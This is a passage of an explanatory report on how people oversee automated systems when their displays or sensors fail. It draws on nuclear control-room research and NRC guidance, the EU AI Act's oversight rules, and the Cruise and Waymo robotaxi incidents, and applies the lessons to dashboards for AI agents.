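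Participants in both groups often accepted wrong advice, including some who had identified the fault. Only three of the 16 rejected nearly all of it. This was partly because the simulator let people steer an aircraft by hand only after it had received advice, so many accepted the advice quickly to take control and then did what they wanted. The "accept" button was also above the "reject" button, which may have encouraged accepting.

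Companies may make a similar mistake if they judge oversight of AI agents by how often people approve the agents' proposals. An office worker may approve a payment because that is the quickest way to open and edit it, so counting approvals could overstate how much the worker trusts the agent. Companies would need to ask separately whether the worker had noticed a fault. In the Delft experiment, participants thought aloud, and their comments revealed more about what they had noticed than their clicks did.

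The display also created conflict between people and the automation, because it showed every safe option and many people preferred their own choice to the computer's. This is useful when the computer's advice is wrong, but it may lead to extra work when the advice is right. Some participants made almost twice as many adjustments as necessary.

### Two professional crews at Halden

Kaarstad, Nystad and colleagues reported a more realistic study in 2019, which the NRC summarises. Two crews from nuclear plants worked through five accident scenarios on a reactor simulator at the Halden Reactor Project's laboratory. One scenario had no instrument failures. In the other four, some readings were missing or wrong, with medium degradation in two scenarios and high degradation in two. The crews had to deal with these failures while also handling accidents such as a ruptured steam generator tube.

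The crews noticed the degraded readings in most scenarios. They missed the others while concentrating on the details of a procedure or on a part of the accident that did not depend on the reading. They usually caught a fault because someone pointed out a suspicious reading to the whole crew, which then checked it against others. Sometimes they found a fault through their own actions, such as when they opened a valve and a reading that should have changed did not.

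Even when the crews detected the failure, they were confused at first and took longer to manage the accident. When they missed it, they had trouble forming an overview. In some cases faulty instruments led them to use the wrong procedure.

The operators said they trusted the displays less after wrong information than after missing information. This seems reasonable, because a blank reading shows exactly what is missing, while an operator who discovers a wrong reading has to wonder which others are wrong. The result is a reason not to fill gaps with unmarked estimates, but the study did not compare blanks with clearly marked estimates. Lower trust also doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions, because it may prompt people to check readings they would otherwise have accepted.

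One person supervising several AI agents would find the crews' methods harder to use. The office worker has no colleague to tell about an odd number, so the organisation would have to provide one or have software compare the sources. The worker could still test a reading by acting, for example by asking the invoice agent to put one harmless test invoice on hold and checking that the dashboard and the accounting system both show the change.

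An operator who tests a display by acting on the plant and watching for a change needs a second source to be sure of the result. In the NRC's example, an operator acts to raise the water level in the pressurizer and sees no change because the sensor is stuck. The level is rising, but the operator may conclude that a pump or valve has failed. In the chemical plant with frozen screens, operators who saw no response kept adjusting the valves until the valves reached their limits.

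People may not use a second source even when they have one. In *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, Youmans and Ohlsson (2005) found that people who had trained on a simulated machine adapted poorly when one of its redundant instruments failed. Practice teaches people to look at their usual instrument without thinking, which is efficient until that instrument fails. The officers of the Royal Majesty had a working Loran-C receiver next to their GPS unit and hardly used it. Training should therefore include periods with the main display off, so that people also develop habits for using the backup.

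### How much weight the experiments can bear

Most participants were students with little training, and their simulations had a few sensors, whereas a nuclear plant has hundreds. In two of the noise studies, every sensor became noisy at once, which is unusual in practice. The NRC considers the results hard to generalise to professional operators, except those of the Halden study. But the Halden study had only two crews, so its researchers analysed it qualitatively. That is too few to show how often other crews would miss a failure, or to separate the effects of missing and wrong readings from the differences between accidents.

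Some of the conclusions depend more than others on who the participants were. Experts might diagnose a much larger share of failures correctly, so "less than half" is a poor forecast for a real control room. Experts may also use an unfamiliar display badly at first. Jones and colleagues say people may need tens or hundreds of hours to become comfortable with a radically new interface. They cite a study by Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1996) in which operators still differed greatly after six months of training.

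Other conclusions follow from how the display works. If software calculates the inflow from the level, the two can't contradict each other, whoever is looking at them. Expertise helps only if it adds outside information, such as knowing that the inlet pump can't deliver that much water. The same is true of an AI dashboard, so this part of the evidence should carry over well. None of these experiments involved AI agents, so it is unknown whether people supervising software agents would diagnose faults better or worse than the students.

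The experiments varied the drawing, the number of sensors, the noise and the links between data. Their results support adding independent sources and making relations easy to trace. None of the experiments compared the same display with and without data-quality labels, so they don't show how much people benefit from a label such as "unvalidated" or "last updated 20 minutes ago".

### Finding misleading failures before a test

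Designers can find many misleading displays without recruiting participants. A method by Kim and Seong (2008), which the NRC describes, uses a plant simulator to produce the displays operators would see in the most worrying accidents and those they would see if various sensors failed. The analyst then looks for nearly identical pairs across the two sets. The last two rows of the table of tank readings above are a small example of such a pair.

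The analysis has to cover failures in a healthy plant and in a damaged one, because the effect of a faulty sensor depends on what is happening. If the question is whether the water level in the pressurizer is dangerously low, an operator who relies on one level sensor will reach these conclusions:

| Level sensor | The level is really low | The level is normal |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Right | Right |
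| Stuck at a normal reading | Wrong | Right |
| Failed low | Right, by luck | Wrong |
| Failed high | Wrong | Right, but the level seems too high |

Testing sensor failures only in a healthy plant would miss the danger of a sensor stuck at a normal reading, and testing them only during real leaks would make a sensor that has failed low look reliable.

The NRC's researchers applied a similar analysis to a system that controls the flow of water to a reactor's steam generators. They considered 22 ways the signals or power of one controller could fail, and traced the effect of each on the control-room displays. Five failures would stop automatic control, so the operators would have to take over. In all five, the displays would show a message but no alarm would sound. The other 17 would not disturb the plant immediately, and in eight of these the operators would get no indication of the fault.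 Such a fault could remain until a second fault or a mistake made it serious.

In one case, the signal for the steam generator's water level fell to zero, but the controller used that signal only for its display. The automatic control would keep working correctly while the display showed no water. An operator who believed the reading might add water until the reactor shut down, but the researchers thought this was unlikely because other readings would show the true level.

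The same situation could easily arise with AI agents if the agent and the dashboard take their data from different sources. Suppose the invoice agent reads the correct bank balance, but the dashboard's copy has failed and shows zero. The worker sees the agent paying bills from an account that looks empty, and either stops it or transfers in money that the account doesn't need. The dashboard should show the value the agent used, with its source, next to any independent value.

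A small team could do this analysis for its own dashboard. If the dashboard has ten important values, and each can go blank, freeze, fall to zero or drift, there are 40 possible failures. Each can happen while the agent is working properly or while it is in trouble, which makes 80 cases. The team can write down what the screen would show in each case and mark those in which a faulty dashboard looks like a faulty agent, or a faulty agent looks fine. It can then inject those faults into a test copy of the system and watch how people respond.

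## Written rules for degraded displays: US nuclear guidance and the EU AI Act

Early on 28 March 1979, pressure rose in a reactor's cooling system at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve above the pressurizer opened, as it should have. When the pressure fell, the control system signalled the valve to close, and a light in the control room went out. The operators concluded that the valve had closed, but it had stuck open. The light showed only whether the valve's electromagnet had power, so it reflected the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before an operator closed a second valve in the same line, and about half of the core melted.

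Other readings pointed to the open valve. The pipe behind it was unusually hot, but the valve had leaked before the accident and the operators blamed that leak. Steam was also forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water up into the pressurizer. A high water level there normally means that the reactor has plenty of water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling.

After the accident, the NRC began requiring control rooms to show directly whether relief valves are open or closed, which dealt with one misleading light. In July 2020 the agency published much broader advice as Section 14 of NUREG-0700, its handbook for reviewing control-room displays. The NRC reprints Section 14 and explains the research behind it in its 2025 report on degraded instruments.

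### The status of the guidance

Section 14 contains sixteen short criteria in four parts. NRC staff use them to judge the designs that companies submit, and may accept a design that departs from a criterion. The binding regulation is much more general and requires "state-of-the-art" human factors principles.

The researchers drew the criteria from older standards, incident reports and the experiments with failed sensors, most of which used students as participants. Specialists then reviewed the criteria, which shows that people in the field find them sensible, but not that crews do better with displays that meet them. The need for some guidance is clearer. The NRC cites a 2000 review by Brill in which about a third of recorded failures in digital plant equipment affected the operators' displays or controls. Brill also found that designers' failure analyses typically leave out the effects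 on the control room.

### Showing whether the instruments work

According to the first part of Section 14, operators have to monitor their instruments as well as the reactor. A top-level screen should show the state of the sensors, monitoring software, automation and communication links, and let operators open more detailed screens. The screens should include performance figures, such as the delay on a link, for operators to compare with the usual values.

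Operators should also be able to request a system check without disturbing the plant. Such a check might have exposed the locked-up annunciator that one crew relied on for over an hour. But people request checks only when they suspect a fault, and that crew had no reason to suspect one. A permanent status screen helps more, provided it doesn't depend on the equipment it monitors.

One criterion, from the 1981 edition of the handbook, is weaker than the others. It calls for a feature that shows the displays and instruments are working, such as the date and time. But a running clock, like the moving paper in FirstEnergy's charts, doesn't show that the readings are live. The criterion's other example, a routine built-in test, is better if the test covers the path from the sensor to the screen.

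### Announcing changes

The second part covers what the display should do when the instruments get worse. It should sound an alarm if the operator has to act immediately and give a quieter notice if not. Notices should also go to the right people, whether in the control room or on the maintenance staff. FirstEnergy's system failed to do this in 2003, when it paged the IT staff about failed servers but did not notify the operators.

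The display should announce a loss of redundancy even when the remaining channel still works, and keep showing it until the lost equipment is back. Suppose that two channels are each out 1% of the time and share a tenth of their failures. If staff repair every failure promptly, the overseer has neither channel about 0.11% of the time. If one channel fails with no change on the screen and nobody repairs it, the overseer depends on the other and has no information 1% of the time, about nine times as often.

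Operators should also get a notice when their screens or controls lag. In the research the NRC reviewed, people controlled a process less well as delays grew, and their corrections became unstable. Many stopped waiting for feedback and acted on their own predictions. Telling operators how long the delay is at least lets them decide how long to wait before adjusting again. The NRC also suggests predictive displays, which calculate the effect of an action before the delayed reading arrives.

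Automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. The tank in the sensor experiments has an inflow of 2.0 m³ a minute. If an automatic valve can raise this to 3.0 and a leak grows by 0.1 m³ a minute every hour, the valve opens a little further each time and the level stays constant for ten hours. Once the valve is fully open, the level starts to fall, and the operator faces a large leak that seems to have started suddenly. Under Section 14, displays should therefore help operators find the causes of faults. Here, a graph of the valve's position would have shown the leak growing from the first hour.

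### Where a value comes from

The third part of Section 14 is the most useful for other industries. Operators should be able to tell four kinds of information apart:

| Kind | How the value arises | Example in a plant | Possible example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-entered | A person types it in | A reading from a gauge outside the control room | The monthly payment limit |
| Directly sensed | Its own sensor measures it | Flow out of a tank, from a meter in the pipe | A payment on the bank's list |
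| Derived | Software works it out from other sensors, although a sensor could measure it | Flow into the tank, from the change in level | Invoices received, from the numbers paid and waiting |
| Synthetic | Software computes something no sensor can measure | Overall status of a safety function | "Agent healthy" |

An operator who knows that the inflow comes from the level sensor won't use it to check that sensor.

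The light at Three Mile Island showed an instruction that the control system had sent, which doesn't fit well into any of the four kinds. No sensor measured the valve's position, no person entered it, and no software calculated it from other readings. Designers could add a fifth label, "commanded", for values like this, which are common in AI agents' dashboards. There, "invoice 214 paid" may mean only that the agent sent a payment request.

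The NRC acknowledges a practical difficulty with labelling. Digital control rooms have far more sensors than older ones, and much of the safety-critical information on their screens is already derived. If nearly every number carries the same mark, operators will soon stop noticing it. Letting the operator select a value and see which sensors feed it is probably more helpful. Section 14 has a similar criterion for validation, that operators should be able to open the individual sensor readings when a check fails.

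### Checks before display

Software should check readings before they reach the screen, and Section 14 describes three ways to do it.

A range check rejects impossible values. Suppose four sensors measure the level in a vessel and read 50%, 51%, 49% and 0%. Their average is 37.5%, a believable level that matches none of the readings. If the software drops the zero before averaging, it gets 50%. The NRC's reason for range checks is that an average can hide a failed instrument.

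Comparing redundant sensors catches wrong readings that are possible but unlikely. If the fourth sensor reads 58%, it passes the range check, but it is 7.5 points from the middle of the group, so the software can reject it if the limit is 5 points. The comparison fails if most of the sensors are wrong in the same way, as the frozen probes on flight 447 were.

Analytical redundancy checks a reading against physics. The NRC's example uses the heat that a reactor's coolant carries away:

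power = coolant flow × specific heat × temperature rise across the core

The specific heat is the energy needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree, about 5.7 kilojoules at the temperature and pressure inside a pressurized-water reactor. The numbers below are typical of a large one. A power of 3,400 megawatts and a temperature rise of 34°C imply a flow of 3,400,000 / (5.7 × 34), or about 17,500 kilograms a second. The software compares this with the flow meter:

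| What has happened | Power (MW) | Temperature rise (°C) | Flow meter (kg/s) | Calculated flow (kg/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,400 | 34 | 17,500 | 17,500 |
| The real flow has dropped by 10% | 3,400 | 37.8 | 15,800 | 15,800 |
| The flow meter reads 10% low | 3,400 | 34 | 15,800 | 17,500 |
| The temperature rise reads 3.8°C too high | 3,400 | 37.8 | 17,500 | 15,800 |

When the flow really drops, the water spends longer in the core and gets hotter, so the two flow figures still agree. A faulty flow meter gives the same low reading, but the temperature has not changed, so the figures differ. The check separates a real loss of flow from a false one, but it does not identify the faulty instrument. In the third row, the power reading could be too high instead, or the measured temperature rise too low.

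The check misses small faults. If the power reading can be off by 2%, the temperature rise by 1°C (about 3%) and the flow meter by 2%, the two flow figures can differ by up to 7% when nothing is wrong. The check also needs a separate measurement of power, such as a count of neutrons leaving the core.

### Why operators see unvalidated data

Section 14 calls a reading unvalidated when the software can't run its checks, for example because a processor or the second sensor is down. The display should clearly mark the reading as unvalidated but still show it, because trained operators may find it useful in judging whether the plant is safe and whether they need to step in.

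There are good reasons to show unvalidated data. "Invalid" means that there is evidence against a reading, while "unvalidated" means only that evidence is lacking. Suppose that each of two sensors is faulty 1% of the time and that they share a tenth of their failures. When one fails, the other is also faulty about 11% of the time (0.00108 / 0.01). The remaining reading is much less trustworthy than before, but it is still right about 89% of the time, and withholding it would leave the operator with nothing. Processors and sensors also tend to fail together during a power loss or an accident, so a display that hid all unvalidated data would go blank when operators most needed it. An Airbus rule similarly silenced flight 447's stall warning when the pilots needed it.

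People may overlook the label and treat the reading as valid, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did with "DR". The criterion relies on trained users, and nuclear operators train regularly in simulators. For someone who checks a dashboard twice a day, it may be safer to show an unvalidated number only after a click, or to require a second source before an irreversible action. IEEE 497, an industry standard for accident monitoring that the NRC cites, similarly requires the designer to provide additional information when software can't resolve an ambiguous reading, so that operators can work out the real conditions.

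Labels may also give a numerical estimate of a reading's quality instead of a word. This works better for noise than for drift, because designers can measure noise.

### Four levels of backup

The last part of Section 14 calls for backup systems when displays or instruments fail. How much the backup must do depends on what the plant intends to do without its normal displays. The NRC's report takes four possibilities from a 2004 guide by the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry. The right-hand column illustrates what each might demand:

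| The crew must be able to | The backup might need |
|---|---|
| Shut the reactor down immediately | A shutdown control and a sign that it worked |
| Hold the current state for a set period and watch for reasons to shut down | The same, plus readings for the main safety functions |
| Raise and lower power | The same, plus controls and readings for the reactor, pumps and turbine |
| Handle upsets and emergencies | Nearly everything on the normal displays |

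Holding the plant in its current state while technicians repair the screens avoids an unnecessary shutdown, but it assumes that nothing else goes wrong in the meantime. That assumption is risky if the displays failed because of a fault in a shared power supply, which may also disturb the plant. A backup that can handle emergencies is safer in this respect, but it costs more and is harder to keep independent, because a second control room's worth of equipment has many more places where it could share a part with the main system.

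For the invoice agent, the equivalents might be controls for blocking all payments, letting approved payments finish while the worker watches the bank's list, changing the limits, and recalling a fraudulent payment. A company can block payments cheaply through its bank. Few companies would build the other controls for one agent, but a company that relies on hundreds of agents might have to.

The backup criterion is one sentence long. The NRC concedes that its guidance treats backups piecemeal, for instance by covering the loss of computerised procedures separately, and lists a more systematic approach as future research.

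The guidance gives more detail on the switch to the backup. When automation fails and hands control back, the display should tell the operators that they now have control and show the steps to take or the procedure that contains them. The instructions need to be kept where the same failure can't affect them, and paper still works well for this. Operators also have to learn when to switch, how the crew's roles change and how to return to the main system once it has recovered.

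### Faults that look like accidents

The display criteria come with guidance on the design process. Companies should find out which instrument faults could look like an accident, and which accidents could look like an instrument fault. The NRC suggests that the second kind of confusion may be more important, because an operator who blames the instrument will probably do nothing about the accident.

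A modern plant has too many displays to analyse them all, so analysts begin with the human actions that matter most for safety and identify the displays those actions depend on. They can then apply Kim and Seong's simulator method or diagram how one wrong reading can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

Three Mile Island's pressurizer is a convenient example. A simplified analysis might look like this:

| What is happening | Level reading | Pressure reading | Valve light | Right response |
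|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much water in the system | High | High | Out | Reduce the inflow |
| Relief valve stuck open | High | Low | Out | Shut off the line and keep adding water |
| Leak in a pipe, with a level sensor stuck high | High | Low | Out | Keep adding water and find the leak |

An operator who relies on the level will reduce the inflow in all three cases, and in two of them this is dangerous. The pressure reading distinguishes the harmless case from the other two, so the display should show level and pressure side by side and the procedure should require operators to check both. Operators also need a sensor on the valve to tell the stuck valve from the leaking pipe. The analysis leads to all three changes before anyone builds the control room.

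### Testing crews with injected faults

After the analysis, the company has to test whether its remedies work. The NRC's human factors review process includes a validation stage, in which crews operate the complete set of displays, controls and procedures. The tests should include failures of sensors, monitoring software, automation and communications. They should also cover the loss of alarms, displays, controls and computerised procedures, and a common-cause failure during an accident.

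Combining the fault with an accident makes the test realistic, because a crew that spots a frozen reading during normal operation may miss it during a leak, as the Halden crews missed some faulty readings. Testers also need a few runs with no fault. Otherwise a crew could pass by distrusting every instrument, which would make it slow and possibly dangerous in a real emergency.

A test can cover only a sample of faults, and testers inject only those they can think of. Recorded incidents are a good source of less obvious faults. The NRC advises companies to look for faults in other plants' experience, although it found little readily available information on how such failures affect operators.

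### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has no counterpart to Section 14. The Act covers high-risk AI systems in many fields, including recruitment, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure and medical devices. The invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the articles below would not apply to it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text on human oversight. The provider, which is the company that develops the system or has it developed, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This includes "appropriate human-machine interface tools". The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

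- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance
- stay aware that people tend to over-rely on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state.

These duties concern faults in the AI system, and the article does not mention faults in the information that the overseer uses to find them. It arguably covers those indirectly, because people can't effectively oversee a system through a frozen screen. The oversight duty applies for as long as the system is in use, so a provider whose dashboard freezes without warning may well be in breach. But a provider could also read the article as requiring only a good interface under normal conditions, and the wording doesn't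 settle the question.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists among the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, or by other means. The article does not require a backup to cover the overseer's display. A recruitment program might keep ranking applicants on a spare server, and so be robust, while the recruiter's screen shows yesterday's ranking.

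Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, also have duties. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, says these include suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise, which resembles the lowest of the four backup levels. The Act does not specify how a deployer should notice a malfunction if the monitoring has also failed.

The articles do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. In general, a system on the market by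 the new date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, so some dashboards may never have to comply.

### The draft European standards

European standards bodies are writing detailed standards for the Act. Once the EU has approved them, a provider that follows them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover, so most providers will probably design to the standards rather than the Act's articles.

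DIN published the draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, in Germany in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its headings include reaction times, overload and conflict, continuous monitoring, alerts that trigger an intervention, automation bias and the transition to a safe state. There is no heading for missing, stale or unvalidated monitoring data, though a clause on continuous monitoring could still cover it. DIN accepted comments until 7 October 2026, and the text may change.

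A companion draft on logging, published as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers how providers choose which events to log, how they store and protect the logs, and which events help a deployer monitor the system. It has no heading for lost or incomplete logs either. Storage and protection preserve existing records, but Microsoft's missing logs in 2024 never reached storage, and the customers who relied on them needed to see that on their own screens.

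The delay to the Act was partly a response to the late standards, but Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. If the standards are delayed again, providers will have to decide for themselves what effective oversight means. Some national bodies offer interim help. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a non-binding guide to human oversight.

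### Detail in law or in guidance

The main differences between the two sets of rules are these:

| Subject | NUREG-0700, Section 14 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Health of the monitoring equipment | Operators should see its status and performance | Not specified |
| Lost redundancy and delays | The display should announce them | Not specified |
| Source and validity of values | The display should distinguish them | Not specified |
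| Backups | Should exist, with guidance on switching | Optional, as one way to make the system robust |
| Stopping the system | Not covered in this section | Required, ending in a safe state |
| Over-reliance on the system's output | Not covered in this section | Overseers must be able to stay aware of it |
| Force | Criteria for reviewers, who may accept departures | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |

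There is a reasonable case for leaving the Act as it is. It covers uses as different as lifts, exam grading and credit scoring, while the nuclear criteria serve one industry with highly trained operators and a regulator that examines each design. A recruiter who reviews a list of applicants once a week has no use for a diagram of communication links. Detailed rules also become outdated, as the 1981 advice about the clock shows, and companies already have many rules to follow. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus gave companies more time without fixing this.

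The nuclear rules support this case more than the table suggests. US law is about as general as Article 14 on most of these points, and the detail is in guidance that companies may depart from if they can justify it. Section 14 of that guidance should therefore be compared with the European standards, where the gap matters. A provider that follows a standard with nothing on lost monitoring data could ship a dashboard that freezes without an alert and still presume that it complies.

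A short clause in prEN 18229-3 would close most of the gap without burdening the recruiter. It could require providers to tell the overseer when monitoring information is missing, late or unchecked, and to explain in the instructions how to respond. The provider of a weekly ranking could comply by putting a date at the top of the list and a sentence in the manual. A company that sells AI for running a power grid would need much more, and could take most of it from Section 14.

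## Remote staff for driverless taxis: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2025

The EU AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to have a stop control that brings it to a safe state. It can be hard to say which state is safe for a driverless taxi. When the car's software can't determine what to do, the car usually stops and requests help from a person in a distant office. In October 2023, a Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a woman, stopped, and then moved off with her trapped underneath before any remote staff could react. In December 2025, during a power cut in the same city, Waymo's taxis stood at dark traffic lights waiting for answers from overloaded staff, and some got in the way of emergency crews.

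### Answering a car's questions

A remote driver steers a car from a distance, while a remote assistant only responds to its requests for help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* describes remote assistance, based on letters that seven American companies sent the senator in 2026. Assistants step in when a car can't proceed or its software has low confidence about how to. They approve a manoeuvre, clarify a confusing scene or suggest what to do, while the software keeps control of the steering, brakes and accelerator. Tesla is an exception because its staff can also take over and drive a car at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

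Cruise's assistants worked in Scottsdale, Arizona. *In a single night* (Jessica Mathews, 2024) describes a control room of cubicles with three screens each, where hourly workers on ten-hour shifts suggested routes to stuck cars. They could get video and sound from a car, along with a computer-drawn record of its path.

A remote driver watches one car all the time, whereas a remote assistant typically joins when a car requests help and has to work out within seconds where the car is, what is around it and what has just happened. Remote assistance also relies on the software to detect when it needs help. If the software misreads a situation with high confidence, it may act without requesting help.

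### The Cruise crash

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi, which had no passengers, braked too late, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

Philip Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together a timeline from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultants Exponent:

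| Time after impact | The car | The remote assistants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Hits the woman at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). The software records a side impact. | Not connected |
| 1.78 s | Stops | Not connected |
| 1.83 s | Starts to pull over | Not connected |
| Within 5 s | Still moving, at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) | Connect to slightly delayed video and sound |
| 5.8 s | Slows down because a wheel is slipping | Connected |
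| 8.8 s | Stops for good | Connected |
| About 3 min | Stationary | Receive a 14-second clip that ends before the dragging |

According to Cruise, the car should have made an emergency stop, but it looked for a place to pull over because its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. A map error also contributed, because the map did not show that the car was already in the outermost lane.

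The car's sensors had recorded several signs that the woman was underneath it. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify them as part of a person. One front wheel spun at perhaps 20 mph because her body was holding the car back. The software slowed the car in response to the slipping wheel, without recognising that she was there. The slowdown probably spared her worse injuries, because the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The NRC warns designers about mistaking an accident for an equipment fault in this way.

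No display could have given the remote staff time to prevent the dragging. The car started moving a twentieth of a second after it stopped, and someone who connected at the five-second mark would have had less than a second before the car began to slow by itself. Koopman argues that the car should have stayed where it was until an assistant approved the move. A ten-second wait would probably have been enough for a person to see or hear that something was badly wrong.

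### What the staff saw

It is still unclear how much the assistants understood. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's regulators quotes a Cruise employee's notes of interviews with the remote team on 10 and 12 October. According to the notes, one operator saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps, and another saw that the car was "already pulling over to the side".

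Koopman concludes that the team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. The notes don't quite support this, because neither quoted remark mentions the woman being under the car while it moved. Quinn Emanuel could not settle the question. It learned of these two operators only after Cruise had laid off about a quarter of its workforce in December. One declined an interview and the other did not respond. A third agent, who was on shift that night, told Mathews that nobody from Cruise had ever asked about it.

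Cruise itself was slow to understand what had happened because the recordings arrived in pieces. The car sent a three-second clip within seconds, and the 14-second one followed at 9:32 pm. The complete recording, 45 seconds from nine cameras, did not arrive until staff brought the car back to a depot. It was ready at 2:14 am, but Cruise's system sent no notice until it had processed all the car's other data, at 6:28. In the meantime, Cruise's press team drafted a statement that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact.

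The missing fact was available much earlier. At 3:45 am an engineer worked out from the remote assistance data that the car had moved one or two car lengths with the woman underneath. A label on the short clip could have warned everyone who watched it, for example "Clip ends at impact. Car moved 20 feet afterwards. Full recording not yet available." Software could have written most of that label from the car's position data.

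### Briefings over a bad connection

On 3 October Cruise briefed several public agencies by video call. Its staff planned to play the 45-second recording and answer questions, without describing the dragging themselves. This plan depended on a working connection, and the engineer who shared the video had trouble with his home internet.

In the call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, the video kept stopping or going black or white. At least two participants said the engineer also once paused it at the impact to take questions and never restarted it. The regulators did not see the dragging. Two of them thanked Cruise and said that a video was worth a thousand words.

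Cruise's employees disagree about how much of the footage California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) saw in its meeting, and a forensic check of the engineer's computer was inconclusive. The DMV says the footage ended when the car first stopped. Three weeks later it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise and officials from the city's transport, police and fire departments discussed the dragging in the one briefing without connection problems.

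The bad connection only partly explains why the regulators were misinformed. Cruise knew that the video had cut out for NHTSA and sent the complete file that afternoon. But its written report the same day also left out the dragging, although the form required details of what happened after the crash. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office. Quinn Emanuel's investigation has limits. Its clients were Cruise and Cruise's owner, General Motors, and the published engineering analysis is heavily redacted, as Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*. Quinn Emanuel also did not interview any regulators.

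People whose video cuts out before the end may not realise there was more to see. If Cruise had sent the file before each call, with its length and a sentence about the dragging, the regulators would have known what to look for.

### A queue at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and they wait until someone answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when it had far fewer cars.

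The cars coped for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and the answers slowed. Some cars stood at intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Waymo (2026) gave these times in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car.

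The stops add up to at least 53 hours (1,593 × 2 minutes), and possibly much more. The count includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic, so some stops had nothing to do with dark traffic lights. Waymo at first refused to give the figures, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA also says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is probably the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

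A simple model shows why the delays grew so quickly. Suppose that ten assistants are on duty and each request takes a minute on average, so the team can answer ten a minute. If requests arrive at random moments, queueing theory gives these waits:

| Requests per minute | Average wait for an assistant |
|---|---|
| 5 | Less than a second |
| 9 | 40 seconds |
| 12 | 6 minutes after half an hour, 12 minutes after an hour, and still growing |

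The numbers are made up, but the pattern is general. A team working at half its capacity can seem well staffed, but if demand rises to slightly more than twice its usual level, requests arrive faster than the team can answer them and the queue never clears. The real queue may have been worse. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff who answered requests in the wrong order could help a car that was still blocked by another. He labels this as partly speculation.

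Remote staff back up the cars' judgment. A small team can usually serve a large fleet because cars need help at different times and for unrelated reasons. The power cut was a common-cause failure of this backup because hundreds of cars needed help at once. The surge in requests also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. City staff called it 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

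Failed phone networks may also have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut knocked out cellular networks, but Waymo attributes the stops to the backlog.

Waymo has since added an alert for a sudden rise in questions from its cars about dark traffic lights, which suggests that nobody could see the pattern clearly on the evening of the outage. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out so that its cars don't need to ask about the lights there, a Waymo product manager told San Francisco's supervisors, as quoted in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

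This should shorten the queue, but it removes a human check when the streets are dark and chaotic. Whether that is safe depends on how often the assistants had been answering "no". If they approved nearly every request, the check added little. Waymo did not give that figure in its filing. The company did say that its cars handled the vast majority of dark traffic lights successfully, and it counted more than 7,000 crossings that day.

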